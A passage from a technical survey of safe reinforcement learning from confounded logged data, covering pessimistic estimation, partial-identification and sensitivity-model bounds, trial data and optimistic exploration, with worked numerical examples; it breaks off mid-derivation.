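Suppose the machine in the running example also accepts an order 2, which appears only 20 times in the log. Order 2 led to the safer manoeuvre 0 in 19 of those cases. The plain estimate of its safety is 0.93, higher than the 0.91 for order 0. With only 20 cases, $\Delta$ is about 0.096, and the lower estimate for order 2 is 0.79. Order 0 has 7,500 cases and a $\Delta$ of 0.007, so its lower estimate is 0.90. PESCAL therefore chooses order 0.

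The penalty can fail when there are very few records. Wang, Shi and colleagues calculate the standard error in their synthetic experiment as $\sqrt{\hat P(1-\hat P)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action occurs in that state. If an order occurs three times and leads to manoeuvre 0 each time, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the order receives no penalty. An exact binomial interval would avoid this.

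Their main theorem bounds the *regret*, the expected shortfall of the learned policy compared with the best one. In simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde\pi)\big] \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\Big[\text{error in } \hat Q_M + V_{\max}\Big(\text{error in } \hat P(u' \mid x) + \sum_m \sqrt{c_1 c_3\, \mathbb{E}\Delta^2} + \alpha\,n_{\alpha}\Big)\Big]$$

$\tilde\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For a given state, action and mediator value, the probability that $\Delta$ is too small is at most $\alpha$. The number $n_\alpha$ is the count of actions plus the count of mediator values, and the constant $c_1$ measures how well the records cover the states that any policy might visit.

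Pessimism improves the guarantee through the constant $c_3$, which is one divided by the lowest frequency with which the earlier decision-makers took the best action. Without pessimism, the corresponding constant depends on the rarest action, whether or not it is the best one. If the log contains the best action half the time and some other action once in 10,000 cases, pessimism reduces the constant from 10,000 to 2 and its square root from 100 to 1.4.

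The state coverage requirement remains strict. Wang, Shi and colleagues consider it plausible when actions have weak effects, as in ride-hailing, where effects are typically between 0.5 and 2 percent. It is less plausible for driving, because a policy that never brakes soon reaches speeds that are missing from careful drivers' data.

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested PESCAL on 50,000 simulated records from a small confounded problem and another 50,000 from the ride-hailing simulator. They compared it with CAL and with two standard methods that ignore confounding, fitted Q-iteration and conservative Q-learning (which, like PESCAL, is pessimistic). With all the ride-hailing records, PESCAL and CAL did about 8 percent better than the standard methods. To create a shortage, the researchers then kept either 15 records or half of them intact and deleted every case with a suboptimal action from the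 rest. CAL and fitted Q-iteration got worse, while PESCAL continued to perform well. Conservative Q-learning improved as they removed records, which they attribute to weaker confounding in the smaller data sets.

This test favours pessimism because the rare actions were always bad. In safety problems, the rare action may be the one that matters, such as an emergency stop that drivers almost never need. A pessimistic method will tend to avoid it for lack of evidence.

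Lu and colleagues apply pessimism to the harder case in which the state itself is hidden and proxies replace the mediator. The learned policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, provided the records cover the comparison policy. Neither result guarantees a minimum level of safety. Even if safety were the reward, a regret bound would show only that the learned policy approaches the safest one, at a rate that includes an unknown constant.

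Jing and Nakahira's condition compares two estimates, so pessimism also does not apply to it directly. The comparison should use a lower estimate of the action's value and an upper estimate of the reference policy's average. If both estimates are low, their difference may still be too high.

### Guarantees for a limited number of records

A finite-sample bound holds for a log of any size, whereas Shi and colleagues' interval is accurate only as the number of records approaches infinity. *SNPL* (2025), which is about learning policies that must not harm chosen outcomes, covers both kinds of guarantee and notes that finite-sample tools are often too conservative when there are many records.

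In the running example, suppose bench tests have established how the machine responds to orders, so the weights are exact, and the 10,000 cases are independent. The reweighted estimate for order 1 is 0.59, and the weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The approximate one-sided 95 percent lower limit is about 0.56. Hoeffding's inequality, a finite-sample bound that uses only the range of the outcomes, here 0 to 9, gives a limit of 0.48.

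Given the front-door conditions, a finite-sample safety bound under confounding is possible for one step, but the same approach soon becomes impractical over several steps. With five orders in a row, the weights reach 59,049, and a Hoeffding bound within 0.1 of the estimate would require about 500 billion episodes.

No result published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give a finite-sample bound on a safety constraint over many steps with a hidden confounder. Several come close. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for safety with high probability from learning to operation, but its model has no hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, treats hidden confounders and gives guarantees on sample efficiency and optimality, but not on safety constraints.

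*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives an exact finite-sample test based on safe-or-unsafe labels for a random sample of recorded episodes. These labels are correct even under confounding because they describe what happened. But the decision-maker's safety record does not carry over to a policy that learns from those episodes without access to $W$.

All of these bounds also depend on their causal assumptions, and a confidence interval does not show whether those assumptions hold. In the earlier example, operators take extra care when $W=1$, which breaks the second front-door condition. The formula then converges to 0.69 for order 1, although that order's true safety is 0.59. With 10,000 records, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.73. A million records would narrow it to between 0.687 and 0.696, moving its lower end further from the true value.

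*Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a stress test with 64 simulated runs. The test shifts the true value that the certificate is supposed to bound, but leaves the evidence used to calculate the certificate unchanged. The certificate covered the true value in all 64 runs for shifts of up to 0.10, but in none at the largest shift. Its average radius was 0.326 throughout.

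A margin for estimation error therefore cannot also cover doubtful causal assumptions. Covering those requires a separate calculation over all the environments compatible with the records. Li and colleagues do this by looking for a policy that is safe in the worst of these environments.

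## Bounds when the data do not determine the safety value

Without a mediator, an instrument or suitable proxies, environments with different safety values can fit the same records. An analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest safety values across these environments, which is called *partial identification*. The lowest value is a guarantee that holds however strong the confounding is, but it is often too low to be useful. Further assumptions or experimental data can raise it.

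### Natural bounds

Suppose a controller always takes action $u$ in state $x$. On some recorded visits to $x$, the earlier decision-maker also chose $u$, so the log records the outcome the controller would have produced. On the other visits the decision-maker chose a different action, and the log contains no evidence about what $u$ would have done, so the safety value of $u$ on those visits could be anything from 0 to 1.

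Write $P_{\text{offline}}(\mathcal{C} \mid x,u)$ for the recorded share of safe next states after action $u$. The true safety of the action then satisfies

$$P(u \mid x)\,P_{\text{offline}}(\mathcal{C} \mid x,u) \;\le\; P(X_{t+1}\in\mathcal{C} \mid x, do(u)) \;\le\; P(u \mid x)\,P_{\text{offline}}(\mathcal{C} \mid x,u) + 1 - P(u \mid x)$$

These are the *natural bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. In the two-state example without a mediator, the decision-maker took action 1 in a quarter of cases, all of them safe. The lower bound is therefore 0.25 and the upper bound is $0.25+0.75=1$.

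| | Recorded safety | Natural bounds | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0.967 | 0.725 to 0.975 | 0.95 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.55 |

The distance between the bounds is $1-P(u \mid x)$, the share of visits to $x$ on which the decision-maker did not choose $u$. More records of the same kind do not reduce this distance.

### Worst cases over several steps

To bound the safety of a whole episode, the analyst can carry the bounds backwards through the Bellman equation. Zhang and Bareinboim call the result the *causal Bellman equation*. They derived it in a 2024 technical report, *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, and published it the next year as *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025). For rewards that are never below $a$, the lower bound is

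$$\underline{Q}^\pi(x,u) = P(u \mid x)\Big[\tilde r(x,u) + \gamma\sum_{x'} P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u)\,\underline{V}^\pi(x')\Big] + \big(1-P(u \mid x)\big)\Big[a + \gamma \min_{x'} \underline{V}^\pi(x')\Big]$$

where $\tilde r$ is the average recorded reward. The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman equation, applied to the visits on which the decision-maker took action $u$. The second assumes the lowest reward and the worst next state on all other visits. The upper bound replaces $a$ with the highest possible reward and the minimum with a maximum. (The printed equations also sum over a next action that does not appear in the terms being added. A program that followed them literally would multiply the future value by the number of actions.)

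The safety value makes the equation simpler. The worst next state is an unsafe one, with value 0, so the second bracket disappears. For a safe state with $k \ge 1$ steps left,

$$\underline{Q}^\pi(x,k,u) = P(u \mid x)\sum_{x'} P_{\text{offline}}(x' \mid x,u)\,\underline{V}^\pi(x',k-1)$$

For a policy that always takes action 0 in the two-state example, each step multiplies the lower bound by 0.725 and the upper bound by 0.975.

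| Steps | Lower bound | True safety | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The lower bound falls quickly because the worst case can recur at every step. Suppose that on a quarter of visits a hidden condition makes action 0 fail, and the decision-maker recognises this condition and takes action 1 instead. If the condition is drawn independently at each step, a controller that always takes action 0 survives ten steps with probability $0.725^{10}$, or about 0.04. This environment reproduces the log exactly, so no better lower bound is possible without further assumptions.

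Unrolling the recursion shows that, for a policy with one fixed action per state, the bound of 0.04 is the share of recorded episodes that stayed safe throughout and in which the decision-maker happened to follow the policy at every step. The new policy would have produced those episodes unchanged, so the bound holds even if the confounder has memory. If 401 of 10,000 recorded episodes meet both conditions, an exact one-sided 95 percent binomial limit, which accounts for sampling error, puts the policy's safety above about 0.037.

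The bound is therefore useful mainly for policies that rarely depart from past practice. For the bound to guarantee 80 percent safety over ten steps, the decision-maker must have taken the policy's action and reached a safe state on about 98 percent of visits. Over a hundred steps, the requirement rises to 99.8 percent.

Zhang and Bareinboim also give two algorithms that estimate the bounds directly from recorded episodes, without first estimating transition probabilities. Ordinary off-policy methods divide by the probability of the recorded action, which depends on the hidden confounder. The new algorithms multiply by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action and use the worst or best state for the remaining probability. They were tested in a small grid world where wind pushed the agent off course, and the behaviour policy could sense the wind but the learner could not.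 Three standard methods gave values far from the true ones. The bounds from 50,000 recorded samples contained the true values, including when the behaviour policy never took some of the actions that the new policy needed.

### Learning from the lower bound

Replacing the average over $\pi$ with a maximum turns the causal Bellman equation into a method for finding a policy. Li and colleagues use this method to train a deep Q-network, Causal-DQN. For each recorded step, they update the network's estimate for the demonstrator's action in the usual way, and update its estimate for every other action as if that action had earned the lowest reward and led to the worst next state.

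Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on twelve Atari games, all with masked recordings. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, it averaged 1.04. Two standard networks trained on the same kind of demonstrations averaged 0.10 and 0.09, and a network that played the masked games itself averaged 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Pong, where the standard networks lost almost every point, it scored 21.0 against the demonstrator's 20.8 by placing the ball in the corners, where the computer opponent could not reach it.

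These scores show that a pessimistic policy can perform well in practice, but they don't include the lower bounds, so they can't be used to judge how tight the bounds are. The network finds its "worst next state" by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest estimate, so it can miss a rare catastrophic state, which would make the calculated bound too high. Training also stopped after a million steps, while the network that played the games itself usually began to improve only after three million, so part of the gap reflects how fast the networks learn.

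### Limiting the strength of the confounder

Natural bounds allow for a decision-maker who recognises every dangerous case. A *sensitivity model* rules out such extremes by capping how strongly the confounder may influence the recorded action. One common version compares the odds of action $u$ when the confounder is known with the overall odds in that state:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^b(u \mid x,w)\,/\,\big(1-\pi^b(u \mid x,w)\big)}{P(u \mid x)\,/\,\big(1-P(u \mid x)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma \qquad \text{for every } w$$

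A cap of $\Gamma=1$ means no confounding. With $\Gamma=2$, knowing the confounder can at most double or halve the odds.

The cap limits how many visits each recorded failure can represent. If the decision-maker takes action $u$ on one in twenty visits under some condition, each recorded use under that condition stands for twenty visits. In general, a recorded use stands for $1/\pi^b(u \mid x,w)$ visits, and rearranging the cap gives

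$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{P(u \mid x)}-1\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi^b(u \mid x,w)} \;\le\; 1+\Gamma\Big(\frac{1}{P(u \mid x)}-1\Big)$$

Multiplying these two limits by the share of visits with both action $u$ and an unsafe next state gives a lower and an upper bound on the action's risk. The natural bounds still apply and are used instead wherever they are tighter.

In the two-state example, the share of visits with action 1 and an unsafe next state is zero. Zero times any finite weight is zero, so every finite cap gives a safety of exactly 1 for action 1, although the true value is 0.55. A finite cap requires that the decision-maker sometimes takes action 1 at every value of $W$. If that were true, an unlimited log without failures would prove the action harmless. The real behaviour policy violates every finite cap because it never takes action 1 when $W=1$.

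The method works better in the variant where the decision-maker takes action 1 by mistake in 5 percent of the cases with $W=1$.

| Cap $\Gamma$ | Safety of action 1, original example | Safety of action 1, with 5 percent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 7.2 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| None | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.98 |

The behaviour policy in the variant satisfies a cap of about 7.2, and the range contains the true value, 0.55, for any cap at least that large. An analyst who chose a cap of 2, believing it generous, would certify action 1 as at least 86 percent safe.

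### Justifying a cap

An analyst cannot estimate $\Gamma$ from the records, because they are equally consistent with no confounding. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend consulting the people who made the decisions, such as the treating doctors. An analyst could ask a doctor how much more often she prescribes a drug to patients who look frail than to others with the same chart.

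Another approach is to treat a recorded factor as hidden by removing it from the model of the decision-maker's behaviour, then measure how far the odds change. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, by Ek and Zachariah, does this with school records from Tennessee. Based on the two most influential recorded factors, it estimates a $\Gamma$ between 1.5 and 1.7. The comparison assumes that the hidden factor matters no more than the recorded ones, which is doubtful if the decision-maker relies on direct observation. For example, an experienced driver responds more strongly to ice than to most of what a car's sensors record.

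Instead of choosing $\Gamma$, the analyst can also report the value at which the conclusion changes, known as the *design sensitivity*. If the variant example requires 80 percent safety for one step, the lower bound for action 1 meets this requirement for $\Gamma$ up to about 3. Readers can then judge whether stronger confounding is plausible. In this example it would be, since the true value of $\Gamma$ is 7.2.

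Pace and colleagues do not need a cap on the strength of hidden confounding, because they measure delphic uncertainty as the spread of predictions across models that all fit the data. The analyst must still choose the possible values of the hidden variable, its prior distribution and the form of the models. The spread will not reflect a danger that none of the models can represent.

None of these approaches covers the case where a decision-maker never takes a certain action under some condition. Firm rules produce this behaviour, for example when a doctor never gives a drug to patients with a visible allergy. If such a rule may exist, the natural bounds are the safer choice.

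### Confounding over many decisions

Namkoong and colleagues extended sensitivity models to sequences of decisions. Their cap compares two values of the confounder and two actions:

$$\frac{\pi^b(u \mid x,w)}{\pi^b(u' \mid x,w)} \cdot \frac{\pi^b(u' \mid x,w')}{\pi^b(u \mid x,w')} \le \Gamma$$

In their model, $x$ can include the whole recorded history. Caps under the two definitions are not interchangeable. The decision-maker in the variant example needs a cap of 7.2 under the first definition and 19 under this one.

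They show with a small example that even weak confounding can badly distort estimates if it affects every decision. A hidden coin toss determines whether an episode ends well, whatever the actions. With $\Gamma=2$, the decision-maker takes action 1 in 59 percent of cases after heads (the good outcome) and 41 percent after tails. Among episodes with ten uses of action 1 in a row, good outcomes therefore outnumber bad ones by $\Gamma^{10/2}=32$ to 1. Estimates from unlimited logged data would put the success rate at 97 percent for always taking action 1 and 3 percent for always taking action 0, although the true rate is 50 percent for both.

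This remedy applies where the confounder affects one decision at a known time. In the treatment of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, a doctor may decide on antibiotics at admission using unrecorded facts, such as signs of other illnesses. The care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements, so only the first decision needs a cap on the confounder's influence.

The simplest bound divides every good outcome by $\Gamma$, which is far too cautious. A better one uses the fact that making some cases count for more must make others count for less. If a share $p$ of recorded uses of an action were safe, the lowest possible safety on the visits where the decision-maker chose another action is

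$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)}$$

In the variant example, with a cap of 5 on this scale, the simple bound for action 1 is 0.18, which is below the natural bound of 0.25. The better bound is 0.75. For continuous outcomes and long histories, Namkoong and colleagues estimate the bound by regression, with the squared error multiplied by $\Gamma$ when the outcome is below the prediction. This takes only one regression for each action available at the confounded step, and they prove that the estimate converges to the bound if the regression model is adequate.

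The tests of the method used simulated sepsis patients and a simulated treatment programme for autistic children. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, comparisons between policies stayed informative at caps above 5 when confounding was limited to one decision. When confounding could affect every decision, the bounds stopped being informative at a cap of about 1.5.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows confounding at every step, but only by a memoryless confounder. In a process with no fixed end, a policy's value depends on how much time it spends in each state. Kallus and Zhou characterise all the distributions of time across states that fit both the records and the cap, and take the one with the lowest value. Their bound is sharp, meaning that no method can improve it under the same assumptions.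 It suits a limit on the share of time spent in unsafe states, but not the whole-episode criterion, because in an endless episode even a small constant risk eventually leads to a violation.

Bruns-Smith (2021), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation*, developed bounds for episodes of fixed length. The sharper ones use an explicit model of the transitions and a technique from *robust* Markov decision processes, which finds the worst transition probabilities within a permitted set. Applying a cap at each step to the policy that always takes action 0 in the original two-state example gives these ranges:

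| Cap $\Gamma$ | Safety over one step | Safety over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.958 to 0.971 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.95 to 0.972 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.89 to 0.974 | 0.32 to 0.77 |
| None | 0.725 to 0.975 | 0.04 to 0.78 |

The range contains the true ten-step value, 0.60, when the cap is at least 3. Action 0 fails only when $W=0$, and the decision-maker's odds of taking it then are a third of the overall odds.

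Bruns-Smith points out that an explicit model also lets experts put a bound on the confounder's effect on outcomes, which may be easier to judge than its effect on decisions. Suppose engineers know from tests that action 0 is at least 85 percent safe under any condition. The one-step lower bound then rises from 0.725 to $0.725+0.25\times0.85=0.94$, and the ten-step bound rises from 0.04 to 0.52, without assuming any limit on the decision-maker's behaviour.

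Later work has focused on confounders with memory. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes memoryless confounders, such as an accident during treatment, from *global* confounders, which keep the same value throughout an episode. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sensitivity model with a global confounder to study what would have happened in a particular recorded episode under a different policy.

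Marmarelis, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Off-policy Predictive Control with Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, apply the idea to *model-predictive control*, in which a controller predicts the results of several action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again from the new state. They limit the hidden confounding between a whole sequence of future actions and the sequence of states that follows, rather than limiting it separately for each decision. This allows for memory and still gives sharp bounds on a plan's outcomes, provided the limit is correct. In simulations of many randomly disturbed systems with arbitrary confounding, controllers with a calibrated sensitivity model tended to earn higher rewards. These results measure average performance and do not establish a minimum probability of completing an episode safely.

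### Adding randomised trials

Natural bounds alone cannot prove that a new policy is better than the behaviour policy. The lower bound counts only the recorded successes in which the behaviour policy acted as the new policy would have, so it cannot exceed the behaviour policy's own success rate. In the two-state example, the highest lower bound for a single action is 0.725, while the behaviour policy keeps the system safe with probability 0.975.

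Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, add data from two randomised trials to close this gap. In their setting, a policy chooses a single action based on two sets of characteristics, $C_1$ and $C_2$. The observational records contain both sets but are confounded. The trials are free of confounding, but one recorded only $C_1$ and the other only $C_2$. Even with all three sources, the effect of an action on people with particular values of $C_1$ and $C_2$ is not identifiable.

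Write $P_u$ for probabilities in a trial that sets the action to $u$, and $\neg$ for "any other value". For an outcome $y$, the probability $P_u(y,c_1,c_2)$ is at least as large as each of the following:

$$\begin{aligned}
l_1 &= P(u,y,c_1,c_2)\\
l_2 &= P_u(y,c_1) - P(u,y,c_1,\neg c_2) - P(\neg u,c_1,\neg c_2)\\
l_3 &= P_u(y,c_2) - P(u,y,\neg c_1,c_2) - P(\neg u,\neg c_1,c_2)\\
l_4 &= P_u(y,c_1) - P_u(y,\neg c_2) + P(u,y,\neg c_1,\neg c_2)
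\end{aligned}$$

The first of the four bounds is the natural bound. The second starts from the result of the trial that recorded $C_1$ and subtracts the largest share of successes that could belong to people with a different $C_2$, which is a natural upper bound from the observational records. The third does the same with $C_1$ and $C_2$ exchanged, and the fourth uses the second trial to limit the amount subtracted. Joshi and colleagues prove that the largest of the four is sharp.

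They illustrate the gain with an artificial example in which the true probability is 0.81.

| Data | Best lower bound |
|---|---|
| One trial alone | 0 |
| Observational records alone ($l_1$) | 0.405 |
| Observational records and one trial ($l_2$) | 0.765 |
| Observational records and both trials ($l_4$) | 0.805 |

In the example, 81 percent of people have this combination of characteristics, so the last row means that the action works for at least 99 percent of that group. One trial alone gives no information about the group, because all its successes might be people with a different value of the missing characteristic.

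The learning method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward and compares that reward with the current policy's average recorded reward. The new policy is certain to match or beat the current one only if its worst-case reward is at least as high as that average. The method returns its best candidate whether or not this condition holds, so the user has to check it.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the International Stroke Trial, which studied whether aspirin helps stroke patients. They created confounded records by selecting patients according to age, sex, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and then hid consciousness from the learner. One trial source contained age and sex, and the other contained blood pressure. On the 30 percent of patients held back for testing, the learned policies led to higher six-month survival than the policy behind the confounded records.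 The choice of bounds made little difference, probably because aspirin had only a small effect, so the results support the learning method more than the new bounds.

Joshi and colleagues assume that the bounds can be estimated reliably and do not analyse sampling error. Sampling error matters more than usual here because the largest of four noisy estimates tends to be too high. In the stroke test, the bounds also depended on the assumptions that blood pressure was normally distributed and that age and sex were independent.

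### A certificate that covers both kinds of error

Ek and Zachariah combine a cap on confounding with a guarantee for a limited number of records. Their method learns a rule for who should receive a treatment, and it limits the *treatment risk*, the share of treated people who do not benefit. A user chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and a confidence level $1-\alpha$, and the learned rule $\pi$ should satisfy

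$$\Pr\big(\text{treatment risk of } \pi \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for any confounding up to the chosen $\Gamma$. Subject to this, the rule should leave as few people as possible with a bad outcome.

1. Split the records in two. With the first part, learn a list of rules, from the strictest internal risk limit to the loosest. Each recorded bad outcome has the largest weight that the cap allows, $1+\Gamma(1/\hat P(u \mid x)-1)$.
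2. With the second part, calculate an upper confidence limit for the worst-case treatment risk of each rule.
3. Starting from the strictest rule, move down the list for as long as the confidence limit stays below $\tau$. Among the rules that passed, choose the one with the lowest estimated share of bad outcomes.

To select a rule that is too risky, the method would first have to pass the earliest rule on the list whose worst-case risk exceeds $\tau$. The confidence limit allows this with probability at most $\alpha$, however many rules follow. (The printed proof takes a different route, which treats a rule's average risk on its own training data as its risk on new data and so overlooks overfitting.)

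Ek and Zachariah ran the method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 2,000 patients each, with $\alpha=0.1$. The hidden factor's true strength corresponded to $\Gamma=2$. With $\Gamma$ set to 1, the method failed to control the risk. With $\Gamma$ set to 2, it kept the risk below the tolerance at the guaranteed rate, but the rules treated fewer people, so more patients in the population failed to recover.

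Another test used data on 4,218 first-grade pupils in the Tennessee class-size study, with a small class as the treatment and a test score at or below the median as the bad outcome. The learned rule assigned nobody to a small class at a low tolerance, some pupils at tolerances of 0.35 and 0.40, and everybody at a high tolerance. Across 100 random splits, the risk stayed within the tolerance at the required rate. The test assumed $\Gamma=1$, meaning no unobserved confounding, which is reasonable for a study that assigned classes at random. It therefore does not show how well the method works under real confounding.

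The certificate covers a single decision and an average over everyone treated. Ek and Zachariah note that the risk may be higher in some subgroups and suggest certifying those separately.

### Screening policies and comparing actions

Bounds on the safety value can sort candidate policies before any of them operates. For a required safety of $1-\varepsilon$ from the starting state $x_0$:

- If $\underline{V}^\pi(x_0,H) \ge 1-\varepsilon$, the policy meets the requirement in every environment that fits the records and assumptions.
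- If $\overline{V}^\pi(x_0,H) < 1-\varepsilon$, it fails in all of them.
- Otherwise the records do not settle the question.

In the two-state example with ten steps and a target of 80 percent, always taking action 0 fails the test because the upper bound on its chance of finishing safely is 78 percent. The log contains no failures of action 1, so the upper bound for always taking action 1 is 100 percent. That policy remains undecided, although its true chance of finishing safely is about 0.25 percent. An undecided policy may therefore be far from acceptable, and it should not operate without further evidence.

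Choosing between two actions takes more than two lower bounds. The lower bound of one action must be at least as high as the upper bound of the other. Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, describe three rules for cases where the ranges overlap. A pessimist chooses the action with the highest lower bound and an optimist the one with the highest upper bound. Hruza and colleagues prefer a third rule, which minimises the most that one could lose by not choosing another action:

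$$\max_{v \ne u} \overline{Q}(x,v) - \underline{Q}(x,u)$$

If this is negative, action $u$ is certainly the best.

The clinic where the physician gave treatment 0 only to the oldest patients shows how the rules can disagree.

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded recovery rate | 0 | 0.375 |
| Natural bounds | 0 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| True recovery rate | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Largest possible loss from choosing it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

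The pessimist chooses treatment 1, which guarantees a recovery rate of 30 percent but is the worse treatment. The optimist chooses treatment 0, and the third rule ends in a tie.

Natural bounds can never show which of two actions is better. The ranges for actions $u$ and $v$ have widths $1-P(u \mid x)$ and $1-P(v \mid x)$, which add up to at least 1. Since both ranges lie between 0 and 1, one cannot be entirely above the other. Namkoong and colleagues likewise describe Manski's bounds as too conservative to show that one action is better than another.

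A cap on the strength of confounding can separate the two actions' safety ranges. In the variant with 5 percent mistakes and a cap of $\Gamma=2$, action 0 is at least 95.6 percent safe and action 1 is at most 94.8 percent safe, so action 0 is safer. The ranges start to overlap at a cap of about 2.4. The true confounding is three times as strong, so the assumed cap is wrong, although action 0 is in fact safer.

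The safety condition of Jing and Nakahira is a comparison of this kind, between an action's value and the reference policy's average. In the two-state example, with one step left and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, natural bounds put the margin of action 0 between −0.14 and +0.36 and that of action 1 between −0.36 and +0.14. The analyst cannot certify either action. The controller can still draw its actions from the reference policy, but the guarantee is then only the lower bound on that policy's safety. Over five steps, this bound is 3 percent, while the policy's true safety is 24 percent.

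## What online data add to confounded records

Bounds from the records often leave open whether an action is safe enough. The controller can settle the question by taking the action, because the data it gathers itself are free of this confounding. But every trial of a dangerous action may cause the harm that the guarantee should prevent.

### Why the controller's own data are unconfounded

The online policy has no access to $W_t$, so its choice depends only on the observed state and perhaps on chance. In the formula for the recorded probabilities, $\pi(u \mid x)$ replaces $\pi^b(u \mid x,w)$. Because $\pi(u \mid x)$ is the same for every $w$, it cancels, leaving the online probability. This works for any online policy that sometimes takes each action in question.

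*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of data with a door, two buttons and a light that is red 60 percent of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person who tries both buttons will find that A works 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. If the same person instead watches someone who sees the colours and always presses the right button, both buttons will appear to work every time.

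Confounding depends on what the decision-maker knew, so old records are also unconfounded if the person who made the decisions had no more information than the controller. Gasse and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where a human player can hardly know more about the machine's internal state than the screen and sound convey.

If the confounder persists over time, the controller's actions can become correlated with it through past observations. Suppose a controller brakes earlier after a near miss, and near misses are more common on icy roads. It will then tend to brake earlier on icy roads, even though it cannot detect ice directly. An analyst can correct for this by including the earlier observations in the state, because the controller chose its actions using only current and earlier observations.

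In the two-state example, a controller that learns the safety of action 1 by trying it fails 45 times in 100. A safety condition reduces such failures but also limits what the controller can learn. Failures will eventually reveal that the condition wrongly permits a dangerous action, but a wrongly forbidden safe action stays forbidden because the controller never tries it.

### Combining records with exploration

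Wang and colleagues use confounded records to reduce the number of online trials. Their DOVI algorithm is for logs that include enough of the confounder for a back-door adjustment, and DOVI+ is for logs with a mediator. Both explore using *optimism*, a standard method in which the controller adds a bonus to each action's estimated value and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger when there is less evidence about the action.

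Before each online episode, DOVI+ works backwards from the last step.

1. It estimates the value of each mediator value in each state, using both the records and the online data so far. The records enter through the front-door formula.
2. It adds a bonus for uncertainty about these values.
3. It estimates the value of each action from the mediator values that the action tends to produce, and adds a second bonus.
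4. It runs the episode with the highest-scoring actions and adds the results to its data.

The first bonus is

$$\Gamma(x,m) = \beta\sqrt{\log\det\!\big(\Lambda + \psi\psi^\top\big) - \log\det \Lambda} = \beta\sqrt{\log\!\big(1+\psi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\psi\big)}$$

$\psi$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe the state and mediator value, and $\beta$ scales the bonus. The matrix $\Lambda$ adds up the evidence from recorded and online steps, so it grows as evidence accumulates, and the bonus shrinks.

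The 10,000 records of orders and manoeuvres show the effect. Suppose each recorded case has features that indicate which of the four combinations of order and manoeuvre occurred. The front-door formula then gives manoeuvre 1 feature values of 0.25 for its combination with order 1 and 0.75 for its combination with order 0.

| Bonus | Without records | With 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre 1 | $0.70\beta$ | $0.028\beta$ |
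| Manoeuvre 0 | $0.70\beta$ | $0.018\beta$ |
| Order 1 | $0.83\beta$ | $0.020\beta$ |
| Order 0 | $0.83\beta$ | $0.012\beta$ |

The log contains 3,000 confounded cases of manoeuvre 1. They reduce the manoeuvre's bonus only as much as about 1,290 online trials would, because three quarters of the weight falls on the 750 cases that followed order 0.

In this example the controller needs only the frequency of each order to calculate the features. For larger problems, Wang and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the features. They also make the strong assumption that the analyst knows either the features, some of which are averages over the hidden confounder, or the confounder's distribution in each state, even though nobody recorded the confounder.

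### The regret bound

The main theorem limits the regret, which here means the total reward that the controller loses over $K$ online episodes by not following the best policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^*(x_0^k) - V^{\pi_k}(x_0^k)\Big]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, $x_0^k$ is the first state, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy without access to the confounder. With high probability, and up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

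$$\text{Regret} \le \Delta_H\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$$

$H$ is the number of steps per episode, $T=HK$ is the total number of online steps and $d$ is the number of features. The factor $\Delta_H$ measures how much the online data add to what the adjusted records already show. For DOVI+ it is a sum of two terms, one for the link from mediator to next state and one for the link from action to mediator. Each has the form

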